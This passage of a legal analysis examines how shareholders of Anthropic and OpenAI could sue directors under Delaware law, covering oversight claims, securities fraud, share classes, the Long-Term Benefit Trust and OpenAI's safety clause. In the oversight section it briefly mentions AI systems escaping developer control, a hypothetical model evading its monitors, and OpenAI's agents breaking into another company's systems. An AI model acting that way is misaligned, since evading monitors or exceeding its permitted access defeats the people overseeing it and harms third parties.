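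Under Section 144, a shareholder can still seek a court order on the ground that the directors failed to follow the company's charter when they approved a deal. This matters at OpenAI, whose charter has a special rule for safety decisions. Section 144 also does not protect an executive who uses a model in secret, unless he can prove that the use was fair, because no one else approved it.

Even a plaintiff who proves disloyalty may be unable to undo the deal. A Chancery judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla after finding that the directors had breached their duties. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored it without deciding whether she was right about the breach. The parties could no longer return to where they had started, since Musk had already done the work. Casemine's *Rescission, Status Quo Ante, and Nominal Damages*, a commentary on the case, notes that the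 shareholder was left with $1 in damages. An AI company could make a similar argument if a director's firm had already used the company's model to build another model.

A deal with a government may raise similar questions. In March 2026 an investor sued Intel's chief executive and the US commerce secretary over the chipmaker's sale of a 10 percent stake to the federal government. The investor filed the complaint under seal and asked for money, according to *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). A shareholder who objected to an AI company giving its model to a government could bring a similar suit, but would need to show that the directors got something for themselves or acted in bad faith. Directors who wanted to stay on good terms with the government would have an ordinary business reason for the deal.

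### Knowingly breaking the law

Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly run it unlawfully, even if the profits exceed the fines. A plaintiff has to show that the company broke the law, that the directors knowingly caused or permitted this, and that it harmed the company. Exculpation does not cover knowing violations, and the demand rule is less of an obstacle when the directors face a serious risk of liability.

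The standard example is *In re Massey Energy* (2011). An explosion at one of Massey's coal mines in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, after years of safety violations and public quarrels between the chief executive and regulators. Shareholders brought derivative claims against the directors. When Massey agreed to sell itself to a competitor, the shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the sale because it would end their right to pursue those claims.

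Leo Strine, then a judge of that court, thought the shareholders had a good case that the directors had knowingly let the company flout mine safety law. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. But he refused to block the sale, partly because shareholders could vote against it. They approved it. In 2017 another judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey stock, and they won nothing from the directors. Lawyers still often cite *Massey* for the rule that directors may not have a company break the law for profit.

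Two suits filed in 2026 apply the same idea to AI. On April 24, an Adobe shareholder sued 14 of the company's current and former directors and officers in a federal court in California. According to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026), the complaint alleges that the defendants knowingly let Adobe train a small language model on hundreds of thousands of pirated books, and that the share price fell by more than 25 percent after authors began to sue. A Microsoft shareholder filed a similar suit in Washington State on June 30, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026). Neither article reports a ruling.

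Both plaintiffs will have trouble proving knowledge. Whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books without permission is disputed, and a director who believed it was legal did not knowingly break the law. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, so a letter from a respected law firm would probably defeat the claim.

A clear safety statute gives a plaintiff a stronger basis for a claim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose Anthropic's framework forbade the release of a certain kind of model before outside testing, and the board released one anyway. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. But as long as federal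 law doesn't override the California statute, a shareholder could argue that the directors had knowingly broken the law, and a judge could order the release to stop. This is probably the most promising route for a small shareholder who wants to block a dangerous release, but it works only if the framework, which the company writes itself, is specific.

The rule could occasionally support the opposite result. If a valid government order required a company to supply a model and its board refused, a shareholder could claim that the board was knowingly breaking the law. The board would presumably reply that the order was invalid, and a court would have to decide that question first.

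### Failing to watch a central risk

Directors can also be disloyal by paying no attention. A lawsuit accusing them of this is called a Caremark claim, after *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid doctors in ways that prosecutors treated as illegal rewards for referring patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement under which the directors promised better supervision and paid nothing. He thought the shareholders had a weak case and described their claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

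In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to prove such a claim. A shareholder can show that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith, so showing that a system worked badly is not enough.

For years almost every such claim failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products infected people with listeria, a type of bacteria, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its managers had known for years about positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and had not told managers to report problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue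 because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. The parties later settled for $60 million.

Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing, after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it even after the first crash. The court let the claims against the directors proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

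Loss of control of an AI system, in which the system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it, looks like this sort of risk. Anthropic sells AI and little else. It warned investors in its IPO filing about AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. A director could hardly testify later that no one had considered the danger. OpenAI's directors would have the same difficulty, since the company's own agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

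The plaintiff would still face two difficulties. First, Delaware judges have mostly used *Caremark* to make directors watch for violations of law, and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks in general. After Russian hackers got into software that SolarWinds sold to thousands of customers, shareholders sued its board for ignoring cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but SolarWinds had not broken any law, and its board had at least assigned the subject to a committee. An AI that escapes its developer's control may cause a catastrophe even if the developer has not broken a specific rule. Statutes like California's reduce this problem by making some safety practices legal obligations.

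Second, both AI companies have safety teams, written policies and regular risk reports, so a plaintiff could not plausibly compare either to Blue Bell. She would have to prove that the directors saw clear warnings and consciously did nothing. She might have a case if researchers reported three times that a model had evaded its monitors and the minutes showed that the board took no action each time, but not if the board asked for a plan that then failed.

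Oversight claims have had mixed results in Delaware. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024) reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit claiming that a telecommunications company's board had failed to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI. The shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court let an oversight claim about sexual misconduct proceed. The court also held, in a 2023 case about McDonald's, that officers owe a duty of oversight, which matters at an AI company because the officers will usually see a warning before the directors do.

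Oversight claims nearly always follow a disaster, because until then the company has no loss to recover. This is a serious weakness when the disaster might be impossible to repair. The claims are useful mainly because they make directors set up a reporting system beforehand. Current law requires only that a board make a good-faith effort. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed in Fortune in May 2026 that judges go further and examine how AI companies make safety decisions: whether they took expert advice and gave reasons, who was responsible, and whether anyone audited the result.

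### False statements to investors

Securities fraud is a matter of federal law, so neither section 367 nor the PBC safe harbor applies. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against it, an investor has to prove six things:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors.
- It did so knowingly or recklessly.
- The statement was connected with a purchase or sale of stock.
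- The investor relied on it. (Courts usually presume this if the stock trades on an efficient market.)
- The investor lost money.
- The falsehood caused the loss, typically because the price fell when the truth came out.

Someone who already owned the stock and merely kept it cannot sue.

Statements about a company's mission are usually too vague to support a claim. Goldman Sachs used to tell investors that "our clients' interests always come first". In 2010 the US securities regulator accused the bank of selling clients an investment that another client had helped to design and was betting against. Goldman's share price fell, and shareholders sued. In 2021 the US Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the bank's statements were, because a generic statement is less likely to affect the price. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class,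 which in practice ended the case. "Responsible development" of AI is about as generic as Goldman's promise, but a statement that an outside laboratory tested a model before its release is specific enough to be proved false.

Risk warnings usually protect a company, but they can also mislead investors. Facebook warned that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this. An AI company could face the same claim if it warned that its models might one day act on their own when it knew that they already had in some serious way.

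A company that says nothing about an unreleased capability has probably not committed fraud under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates that part of the rule only if it makes another statement misleading.

Investors who bought in Anthropic's public offering can also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement contained an important falsehood. They need not prove that anyone lied on purpose or that they relied on the falsehood. But the law measures their loss from the price they paid, up to the offering price of $83. With the shares trading at about $119 in early December 2026, an investor who still held the stock would have no loss to recover.

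Courts take false statements about AI seriously. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about exaggerated AI capabilities. A company can therefore be liable under state law too if it attracts investment by presenting AI as a working product when it is not. In June 2026, a shareholder brought a federal class action accusing Microsoft of overstating its success with AI, according to The D&O Diary. Investors can win fraud suits even against very rich defendants. Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit* reports that in July 2026 Musk lost his bid for a new trial after a jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's shareholders, although the judge trimmed the verdict.

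A successful plaintiff gets money, most of which normally comes from the company and its insurers. The lawsuit may also make internal documents public and make the company more careful about what it tells investors. It will not lead to a court order about how the company uses a model. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that treating shareholders unfairly is not securities fraud if the company tells them the truth about it. A board could therefore respond to a lawsuit over a broken safety promise by withdrawing the promise and releasing the model.

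### Whether a new label avoids the threshold

A shareholder who cares about the public benefit but owns too little stock to enforce the balancing duty will be tempted to present her complaint as one of these four claims. Delaware judges generally look at what a claim is about rather than what the plaintiff calls it. They would almost certainly treat a complaint that the directors were "disloyal to the mission" as an action to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 would bar it.

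A sensible test would be whether the claim still makes sense if the company is not a PBC. An executive who uses a model to enrich his own fund wrongs shareholders whether or not the company is a PBC, and so does a board that knowingly breaks a safety statute. No court has adopted this test, but it follows from the wording of section 367.

Oversight claims are the hardest to classify. If a plaintiff alleges that the board ignored a danger to humanity, a judge may well treat her suit as a balancing claim. But she could instead allege that the board ignored warnings of an accident that would bankrupt the company, which is the argument that worked against Blue Bell. The same board minutes could support either complaint, so a small shareholder would be better off alleging the danger to the company.

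A claim that avoids the ownership threshold may still fall within the safe harbor. Section 365(b) covers any "decision implicating" the balancing duty, a much broader phrase than the one that triggers the threshold. In *Drakes Landing*, MPower's shareholders accused the directors of ordinary breaches of duty in a sale of control, and Cook still applied the safe harbor. Almost every important decision about a powerful model affects both profit and the public, so directors at Anthropic and OpenAI will nearly always be able to invoke it.

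These defenses should not defeat a good claim of one of these kinds. The safe harbor requires directors to be disinterested, and a director with a conflict is not. A board that never set up a reporting system may have made no decision for the safe harbor to protect. The outcome is less certain for claims about lawbreaking, because a board might break the law after careful study and with no personal stake. A judge would probably answer that no person of sound judgment approves of deliberate lawbreaking, or that the balancing duty concerns only lawful choices. Delaware allows companies to form only for lawful purposes, and nothing in the PBC sections changes that.

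A plaintiff would gain very little by calling a failure to balance "bad faith," because section 365(c) normally prevents that label from exposing directors to damages. She would need facts showing that the directors committed a wrong other than the failure to balance.

The choice of claim matters more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. A shareholder with $500,000 of Anthropic stock can bring a balancing claim if she finds three others who hold as much. At OpenAI, the threshold for that claim is about $25 billion of stock. An employee with $500,000 of OpenAI stock has no realistic chance of meeting it, and can sue the directors only over wrongs like these.

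## Anthropic: what its charter and share classes leave to shareholders

Anthropic's outside shareholders can sue over the balancing duty fairly cheaply, but they can hardly ever win a vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold one share that doesn't trade on the Nasdaq, and these two shares give their holders control over almost everything that shareholders normally decide.

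### Five classes of stock

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Economic rights here are the rights to dividends and to a share of the money if someone buys the company or it closes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
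| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |
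| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers nearly everything that comes before shareholders, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The founder share (Class F) carries 50.1 percent of that vote, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so if they all voted the same way they would probably have 55 to 60 percent of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but this would not affect the founder share's percentage.

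Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the company began preparing these in the summer of 2026, partly to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Outside shareholders could still decide a vote if the co-founders disagreed. If fewer than four of the seven co-founders agree on how to vote the founder share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

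Listed PBCs often warn investors about lawsuits over the balancing duty. Lemonade, an insurer, has told its shareholders that such suits could be costly and distract its managers. Anthropic's own filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, is blunt about votes: holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". An investor who has read that can hardly claim that Anthropic misled her about her influence, but she keeps her right to sue the directors.

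Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares are worth about $100 billion at early December prices. If the fund is a separate legal owner, it would easily meet the ownership threshold, but it is unlikely to sue Anthropic because Anthropic set it up.

### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic tells investors that the trust's directors make up a majority of the board, which is accurate as a count of seats but overstates the trust's control. The trust elects three directors by itself, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Shareholders elect three more in the general vote, which the founder share decides. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

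If the trust's three directors want to withhold a new model and three others want to sell it, the seventh director decides. The trust cannot replace that director with a more cautious one unless the committee agrees, and the founders cannot appoint an ally unless the trust has nominated that person. The seat will therefore tend to go to someone acceptable to both sides, and outside shareholders have no part in the choice.

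In October 2026 the trust had three directors in office and one vacant seat, which is probably the one that now needs the committee's consent. An empty seat may favor management because, according to loops, the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would win a three-to-three split over whether to release a model.

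Outside investors also seem to have lost a board seat. Before the listing, preferred shareholders, mostly venture capital funds and other backers, had their own director. The founder share now controls the election of all three directors the trust has no part in choosing.

The trust's influence comes mainly from choosing directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

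The trustees have a direct say over some releases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and another executive normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an exception in which both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. A company in a close race would probably use that argument, so the exception could matter a good deal. But it is part of a company policy that Anthropic has rewritten more than once.

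The charter in force before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could therefore learn of a planned transfer while there was still time to stop it. Ordinary shareholders had no right to this notice.

### Replacing a director

To remove a director who voted for a reckless release, outside shareholders would need the founder share's votes if the general vote elected that director. If the trust elected the director, they would need the trust's support, because Delaware law generally allows only the class of stock that elects a director to remove that director without cause. To remove the seventh director, they would need the support of both the trust and the nominating committee. Even if everyone who bought stock in the November offering voted together, they could not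 remove any director unless the co-founders were divided.

The co-founders can replace the three directors elected in the general vote much more easily, though the law puts some limits on how they use their votes. In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), the controlling shareholder of a chain of appliance and hardware stores removed two directors to stop a plan to liquidate most of the business. Laster held that a controlling shareholder who votes to change a company's course must not harm the company or its other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. The shareholder met this standard because he sincerely believed, after some study, that the plan would destroy value.

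An Anthropic shareholder could bring a similar claim if the co-founders removed a cautious director to push a release through. She would have to show that the co-founders harmed the company or its shareholders, and a profitable release might not harm either.

Shareholders who cannot vote a director out can occasionally have a court remove the director. Under section 225 of Delaware's company law, the Court of Chancery may remove a director whom a court has already found disloyal, if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. A shareholder can ask for this on the company's behalf, but she would first have to win a separate case against the director, so the process is too slow to stop a release that is a month away.

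### Changing the mission or dropping PBC status

Anthropic has changed its stated purpose before. Its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later charters refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions are so broad that the change probably affected no decisions, but a future amendment could remove the reference to responsible development or make profit the priority.

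Under Delaware's default rule, the board proposes a charter amendment, and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it. Since 2020 the same rule has applied to a company that wants to stop being a PBC. A charter can set stricter requirements, and Popular AI describes the employees' Class E stock as voting on "specified protections", which may include some of these changes. Without stricter requirements, the founder share alone is enough to win the shareholder vote.

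The co-founders would also need the votes of four of the seven directors. The three directors whom the trust elects alone could block the amendment if the seventh director joined them. If the seventh sided with the founders, Anthropic could drop its public benefit without the support of any outside shareholder or any of those three directors.

A shareholder who objected could sue the directors for proposing the change, or the co-founders for approving it. *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) suggests she would lose. With its controlling shareholder's approval, TripAdvisor had decided to move its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada, where directors are harder to sue. Other shareholders argued that the move gave the directors and the controlling shareholder a personal benefit. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because nobody was suing or threatening to sue them when they made the decision, and protection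 from hypothetical lawsuits was too speculative to count.

Anthropic's directors could make the same argument if they dropped PBC status when there was no dispute. A judge would be more suspicious if they dropped it during a dispute over a model, especially if a shareholder had already filed a complaint.

After the change, an investor who wanted the company to sell a model it was withholding would be somewhat better off, because the directors could defend the delay only by arguing that it was good for the company.

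### Ending or overriding the trust

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It planned for five trustees, whose power over the board would grow until they chose a majority. The trustees elect their own successors, but before the listing, investors had a way to remove the trust. Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity.

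*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's drafters, described how the arrangement could be amended. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent, which the drafters called a "failsafe" that protected shareholders. The required supermajority would grow over time because the drafters thought more powerful technology called for a firmer commitment.

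Anthropic did not publish the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how strong a check this was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, pointed out that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach the supermajority easily. When loops examined the charter in force in October 2026, it had no provision for overriding the trust, and converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic released with its listing documents later that month.

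The power to override the trust now seems to belong mainly to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founder share counts in the vote, outside investors almost certainly cannot overrule it alone, because Class A stock never carries more than 49.9 percent of the vote.

The co-founders are an odd choice to hold this power, because the trust exists partly to supervise management and they include the chief executive and the president. They need the employees' support to use it, but employees who own stock may want the same products released.

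### Suing to enforce the trust

A shareholder who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duties faces a much higher barrier than one who wants to sue the directors. The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to serve a goal and has no beneficiaries who could go to court, so its founding agreement has to specify who may enforce it. Sharma reports that outside shareholders need at least 10 percent of the voting power to do so, not counting the founder share or any shares the trustees own. They must have held that stake continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends.

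Ten percent is probably close to a billion shares, nearly as many as Anthropic sold in its offering, and would cost roughly $100 billion. An investor who first bought stock at the listing could not qualify before November 2027, no matter how much she owned. The trustees, Anthropic itself and the co-founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but each of them helped create the arrangement or has power under it.

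The trust could not sue over the balancing duty itself. It owns one share out of about 13 billion, far less than 2 percent, and the alternative $2 million test in section 367 depends on market value. The trust cannot sell its share, so the share has no market value, even though the right to choose most of the board of a trillion-dollar company is arguably worth more than $2 million.

The trustees also cannot make up the difference themselves, because they own no Anthropic stock, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The trust could join a lawsuit with shareholders who met the threshold, but its share would add nothing to their total.

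With one share, the trust can still sue over matters outside section 367. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had properly elected, the trust could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who held the seat. That would often be more useful than a balancing suit, because a new director can vote on the next release, whereas a court hearing a balancing suit would probably only tell the existing directors to reconsider.

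A co-founder who broke with the others would be much better placed to sue over balancing. Each co-founder owns stock worth about $28.5 billion at early December prices and is likely to know what the company has built. But a co-founder who had approved the decision would have trouble challenging it later.

### When founder control ends

The founder share disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain at the company for 90 days. Five would have to leave, so founder control could easily last for decades.

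The Class A stock would then decide the general vote, and outside shareholders could elect three directors, though not most of the board, and block charter amendments. With this added influence, they would have less need to sue. The trust's share has no expiration date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have gone. He describes it as suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety in particular.

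### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that investors have good reason to want a way to remove people like Anthropic's trustees. They call such people self-appointed mission guardians, because the guardians answer only to themselves and help decide how much profit to give up for the company's mission. Fried and Reiter think guardians may do too much and end up hurting both the investors and the mission. This adds to the usual worry that guardians will do too little, since founders, investors and employees with stock all push for profit.

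The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give the brand a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

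Several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its control, although the directors had considered those sales inconsistent with the brand's mission. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

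The harm to investors is harder to measure. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's stock fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. The ice cream dispute cannot explain the whole fall, because Unilever also warned about its profit margins that week, and in January 2022 investors disliked its failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

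Fried and Reiter's other example is the brief firing of Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023. The nonprofit's directors apparently fired him partly because of safety concerns. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. After Altman returned, most of the directors who had removed him left. Several researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left too, and some of them founded competing companies.

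Two cases are a very small sample, and Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere. Ben & Jerry's directors did the job well for two decades. The 2023 episode could also mean that OpenAI's directors had too little power to make their decision last.

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was less likely to have such a crisis because a supermajority of its shareholders could end the trust, a power they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expected guardians to back off from a plan that investors really disliked. He and Reiter acknowledge that trustees who fear dismissal are also less able to protect the public.

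Investors' power to end the trust may defeat its purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says the whole point of the trust is to act against the interests of "massively incentivized stakeholders". If investors can end the trust whenever it becomes expensive, the trustees can protect the public only when doing so costs investors little. Withholding a decisive capability would be extremely expensive, so investors would want to use their power to prevent it.

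The same objection applies, less strongly, to a lawsuit by investors who want more profit. If judges let these investors overturn any costly decision by the trust's directors, the trust would have little independence left. The safe harbor prevents this in most cases, since a decision does not lose its protection merely by costing investors a lot.

The November listing has weakened Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic, which rested on the investors' power over the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and employees than about outside investors. The founders have tens of billions of dollars at stake, so they would probably stop the trust if it were about to ruin the company. They might also stop it if it were right to restrain them, and an outside shareholder who wanted to defend the trust could not save it by voting.

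## OpenAI: the duty to consider only the mission on safety

OpenAI's charter forbids its directors from weighing profit in decisions about safety and security, whereas Anthropic's directors may weigh it in every decision. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the OpenAI clause in October 2025. To sue OpenAI over the ordinary balancing duty, shareholders must own at least 2 percent of its stock, a stake worth many billions of dollars. If the owner of a single share could sue over the safety clause, OpenAI would become easier to sue over safety than Anthropic.

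### What the clause requires

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a charter clause that requires the board of OpenAI Group to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to the memorandum just before the restructuring closed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained the same commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On other matters, such as prices or hiring, the directors owe the usual balancing duty.

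The ban on considering "any other interest" covers not only profit but also the interests of the people the company affects, which section 365(a) otherwise requires directors to weigh. On a safety question, OpenAI's directors may weigh those people's interests only as part of the benefit to humanity. For example, when the board decides whether to withdraw a model, it may not separately consider the interests of a hospital that depends on that model.

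Directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, describes the argument that OpenAI needs capital to build safe AI, so profit helps the mission. A board could justify releasing a risky model by saying it needed the revenue to stay ahead of a developer it considered reckless. The clause does not clearly forbid this reasoning, and a judge would struggle to distinguish it from a wish to please investors.

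OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does not mention safety, and OpenAI removed references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who sees the removal as a signal that profit now ranks higher. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, which would help a plaintiff. But the clause would allow a director to vote for an early release if they sincerely believed that humanity would lose more from a year's delay than from the risks of releasing early.

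### What counts as a safety and security issue

The clause covers all actions and decisions that members of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee take in that role. It also covers the Group board's decisions on "such matters". The memorandum does not define the phrase further. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates that monitors the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has never published its interpretation. The contract that gives the committee its powers over the Group is not public either.

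Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon is plainly a safety issue. It is less clear whether a contract with the Pentagon is one, or a purchase of chips that would speed up the next training run. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) regrets that the clause does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to explain in its charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit humanity, because a charter is public and durable, but the clause that the attorneys general accepted does not define either term.

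In practice, the board will decide whether an issue concerns safety, and therefore which duty applies. An investor who wanted a withheld model released would argue that the board had labeled a commercial decision a safety decision. A campaigner trying to stop a release would argue that the board had labeled a safety decision a commercial one. Nearly every choice about how to use a decisive capability has some bearing on safety, so the clause should cover most of these decisions. OpenAI might argue, however, that it covers only technical safeguards and not the choice of customers or the price.

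### Whether a charter can set section 365 aside

The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, which gives the board the power to run the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. A charter that provides otherwise also determines how far the board's powers and duties apply and who carries them out. Companies normally use this provision to give some of the board's power to another person, but OpenAI's charter uses it to restrict what the directors may consider.

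An investor could argue that the clause is invalid. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests and, unlike section 141(a), has no exception for charters that provide otherwise. Under section 361, the special rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) override ordinary company law where the two differ. And section 102(b)(1), which allows a charter to limit directors' powers, does not allow terms that contradict Delaware law.

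OpenAI could reasonably reply that section 141(a) lets a charter set how far directors must perform the duties the law imposes on the board, and that balancing is one of those duties. Section 365(a) also doesn't specify how much weight each interest must get. If the charter gives shareholders' financial interests no weight on one subject but directors weigh them on all others, the board arguably still balances. Investors who bought stock after October 2025 could also have read the clause before buying.

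No court has ruled on this, but a judge would probably uphold the clause. An investor would gain little from defeating it, because the board would return to the ordinary balancing duty. That duty still allows the board to put the mission first, and the PBC safe harbor would protect that choice.

### Whether one share is enough to sue

Section 367's ownership threshold applies to any action "to enforce the balancing requirement". A director who may consider only one interest has no interests to balance, so a shareholder could argue that a suit over the mission-only duty enforces the charter and falls outside section 367. The table shows what depends on whether section 367 applies. All of this is inference from the statute's wording, since no court has interpreted a clause like OpenAI's.

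| | If the suit enforces the balancing duty | If the suit enforces only the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Stake needed | 2 percent of the shares | One share |
| PBC safe harbor | Protects an informed, disinterested board | May defeat a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, but probably not a request for an order to obey the charter |
| Damages from directors | Very unlikely, because of section 365(c) | Possible if a director knowingly broke the clause |

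Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among the company and its shareholders. If a charter said that the company would never make weapons, the owner of one share could ask a judge to stop it from making them. Section 367's ownership threshold would not apply. The legislature could have applied that threshold to every suit over a PBC's mission, but it covered only suits to enforce the balancing requirement in section 365(a).

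OpenAI would answer that the clause is its way of balancing. The clause is in Article III of the charter, which also states the public benefit. The threshold was meant to screen complaints that directors gave too much weight to profit. The clause also makes little sense outside a PBC, because an ordinary company's directors must ultimately serve the value of its stock. A judge who agreed would treat the suit as a balancing claim.

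The wording favors the small shareholder. A judge might still hesitate to read it that way, because section 367 would then protect OpenAI from small shareholders' lawsuits on every subject except the one most likely to provoke them.

A third possibility, section 124, is a poor fit. It lets any shareholder ask a court to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do, but the mission-only clause does not limit what OpenAI may do. OpenAI may release any model it likes, as long as its directors decide for permitted reasons.

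A shareholder who avoided the threshold might still face the demand rule for derivative suits, even if she argued that the charter is a contract. In *El Paso Pipeline v. Brinckerhoff* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a claim based on a partnership agreement as derivative because the partnership had suffered the loss. A plaintiff who wanted only an order to follow the charter would have a better argument for suing directly.

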